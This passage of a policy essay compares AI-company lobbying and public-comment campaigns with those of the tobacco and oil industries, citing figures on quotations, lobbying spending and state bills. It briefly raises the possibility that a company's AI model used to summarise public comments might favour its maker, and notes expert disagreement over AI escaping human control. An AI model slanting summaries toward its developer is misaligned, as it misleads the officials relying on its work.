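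The rules are also technical, and officials and reporters depend on the industry to explain its products. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which technology company representatives supplied 67% of the *New York Times*'s quotations about AI and civil society groups supplied 6%. In federal AI proceedings, Tran and colleagues found that when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39% when universities cited theirs. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research. But an official may have no way to check a company's study of its own model if nobody else has the same access.

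The tobacco, oil and AI industries differ most in how united they are. The big cigarette companies funded joint research and lobbying bodies for decades, and most oil companies opposed climate rules together until BP and others began to break away in the late 1990s. AI companies disagree in public. Anthropic funds a campaign for stricter rules, and a single company can seem to be on both sides. Stan points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) that OpenAI asked California to toughen a law it had once fought, while its president was helping to fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override the states. Stan argues that this is because OpenAI cares less about where the rules are made than about helping to write them.

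Rivalry between AI companies gives officials more than one expert source and gives each company a reason to expose the others' campaigns. It protects the public less when the companies agree. If every large developer accepted a rule that small competitors couldn't afford to follow, officials might mistake the companies' agreement for public consensus.

AI companies also face a public that is already wary. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in October. Cigarette companies had an easier audience when they began their campaign of doubt in the 1950s, because nearly half of American adults smoked and many were glad to hear that the danger was unproven. An AI company that wants lighter rules may gain more by convincing legislators that voters don't care much about AI than by trying to make voters like it.

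Science gives officials less help in judging experts on advanced AI than it did on tobacco. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so an expert who still denied it deserved suspicion. Well-informed researchers, many of them with no sponsor, disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Officials therefore can't identify paid experts by the positions they take, and a campaign on either side can quote sincere scientists without inventing doubt or alarm. Tobacco is a closer comparison for harms such as deepfakes, where the evidence is much firmer.

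Unlike tobacco and oil companies, AI companies make chatbots that could persuade voters and software that is increasingly used to read public comments. IFP used AI to extract recommendations from the Action Plan comments. Tran and colleagues used a Google model to find the citations in comments on AI policy and an Anthropic model to help classify them. They checked 623 of the Anthropic model's classifications by hand, and 620 were right. Nothing suggests that either model favoured its maker, but an agency that uses a company's model to summarise comments about that company should also check a sample of the model's work by hand.

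### Does public input matter enough to worry about?

Companies can also influence officials by lobbying them directly. In *AI Boom on K Street*, Moore (2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 3,570 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, or 26% of the total. Corporations and their trade groups made up 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

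Public opinion seems to limit what lobbyists can get, so a company has reason to change what legislators believe the public will tolerate. Lobbyists couldn't save Cruz's proposed pause on state AI laws in 2025. State officials of both parties had objected to it, and few senators wanted to defend it to voters. Lobbying probably matters more than public input for the details of a bill, because a lobbyist can ask for a particular exemption and explain why, while people who send 10,000 letters can only support or oppose the whole bill.

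Paid campaigns can also tell people things they need to know. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that opposed the pause, was preparing advertisements to remind conservatives that Cruz and other conservative politicians had once warned about AI "going rogue". A viewer could learn that a pause was under discussion and that Cruz, its sponsor, had expressed fears about the technology. Campaigns can also publicise a consultation that the government has barely advertised, though usually only to people likely to agree with them.

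Well-funded campaigns on opposite sides can offset each other only on the questions they are arguing about. Anthropic and the Alliance for Secure AI have both spent money in support of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But copyright, the subject that most individuals raised in their comments on the Action Plan, has hardly featured in the contest between the AI super PACs. Publishers and film studios can pay to press the issue, but their interests aren't always the same as an illustrator's.

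Fear of astroturfing can also distort public input, because it gives officials an excuse to ignore people. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Anthropic does lobby for some state laws. But legislators introduced more than 1,000 state AI measures that year, on subjects from deepfakes to surveillance, and one company can't have been behind most of them. Supporters of strict rules make the same mistake if they assume that everyone on Build American AI's list was duped, since some of them may well want a single national law.

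Officials could easily have dismissed the copyright comments as the product of a campaign. Thousands of short, angry messages made the same complaint, many without a name, and form letters on the subject were in circulation. But illustrators who feared for their income and had never written to the government before would have sent similar messages.
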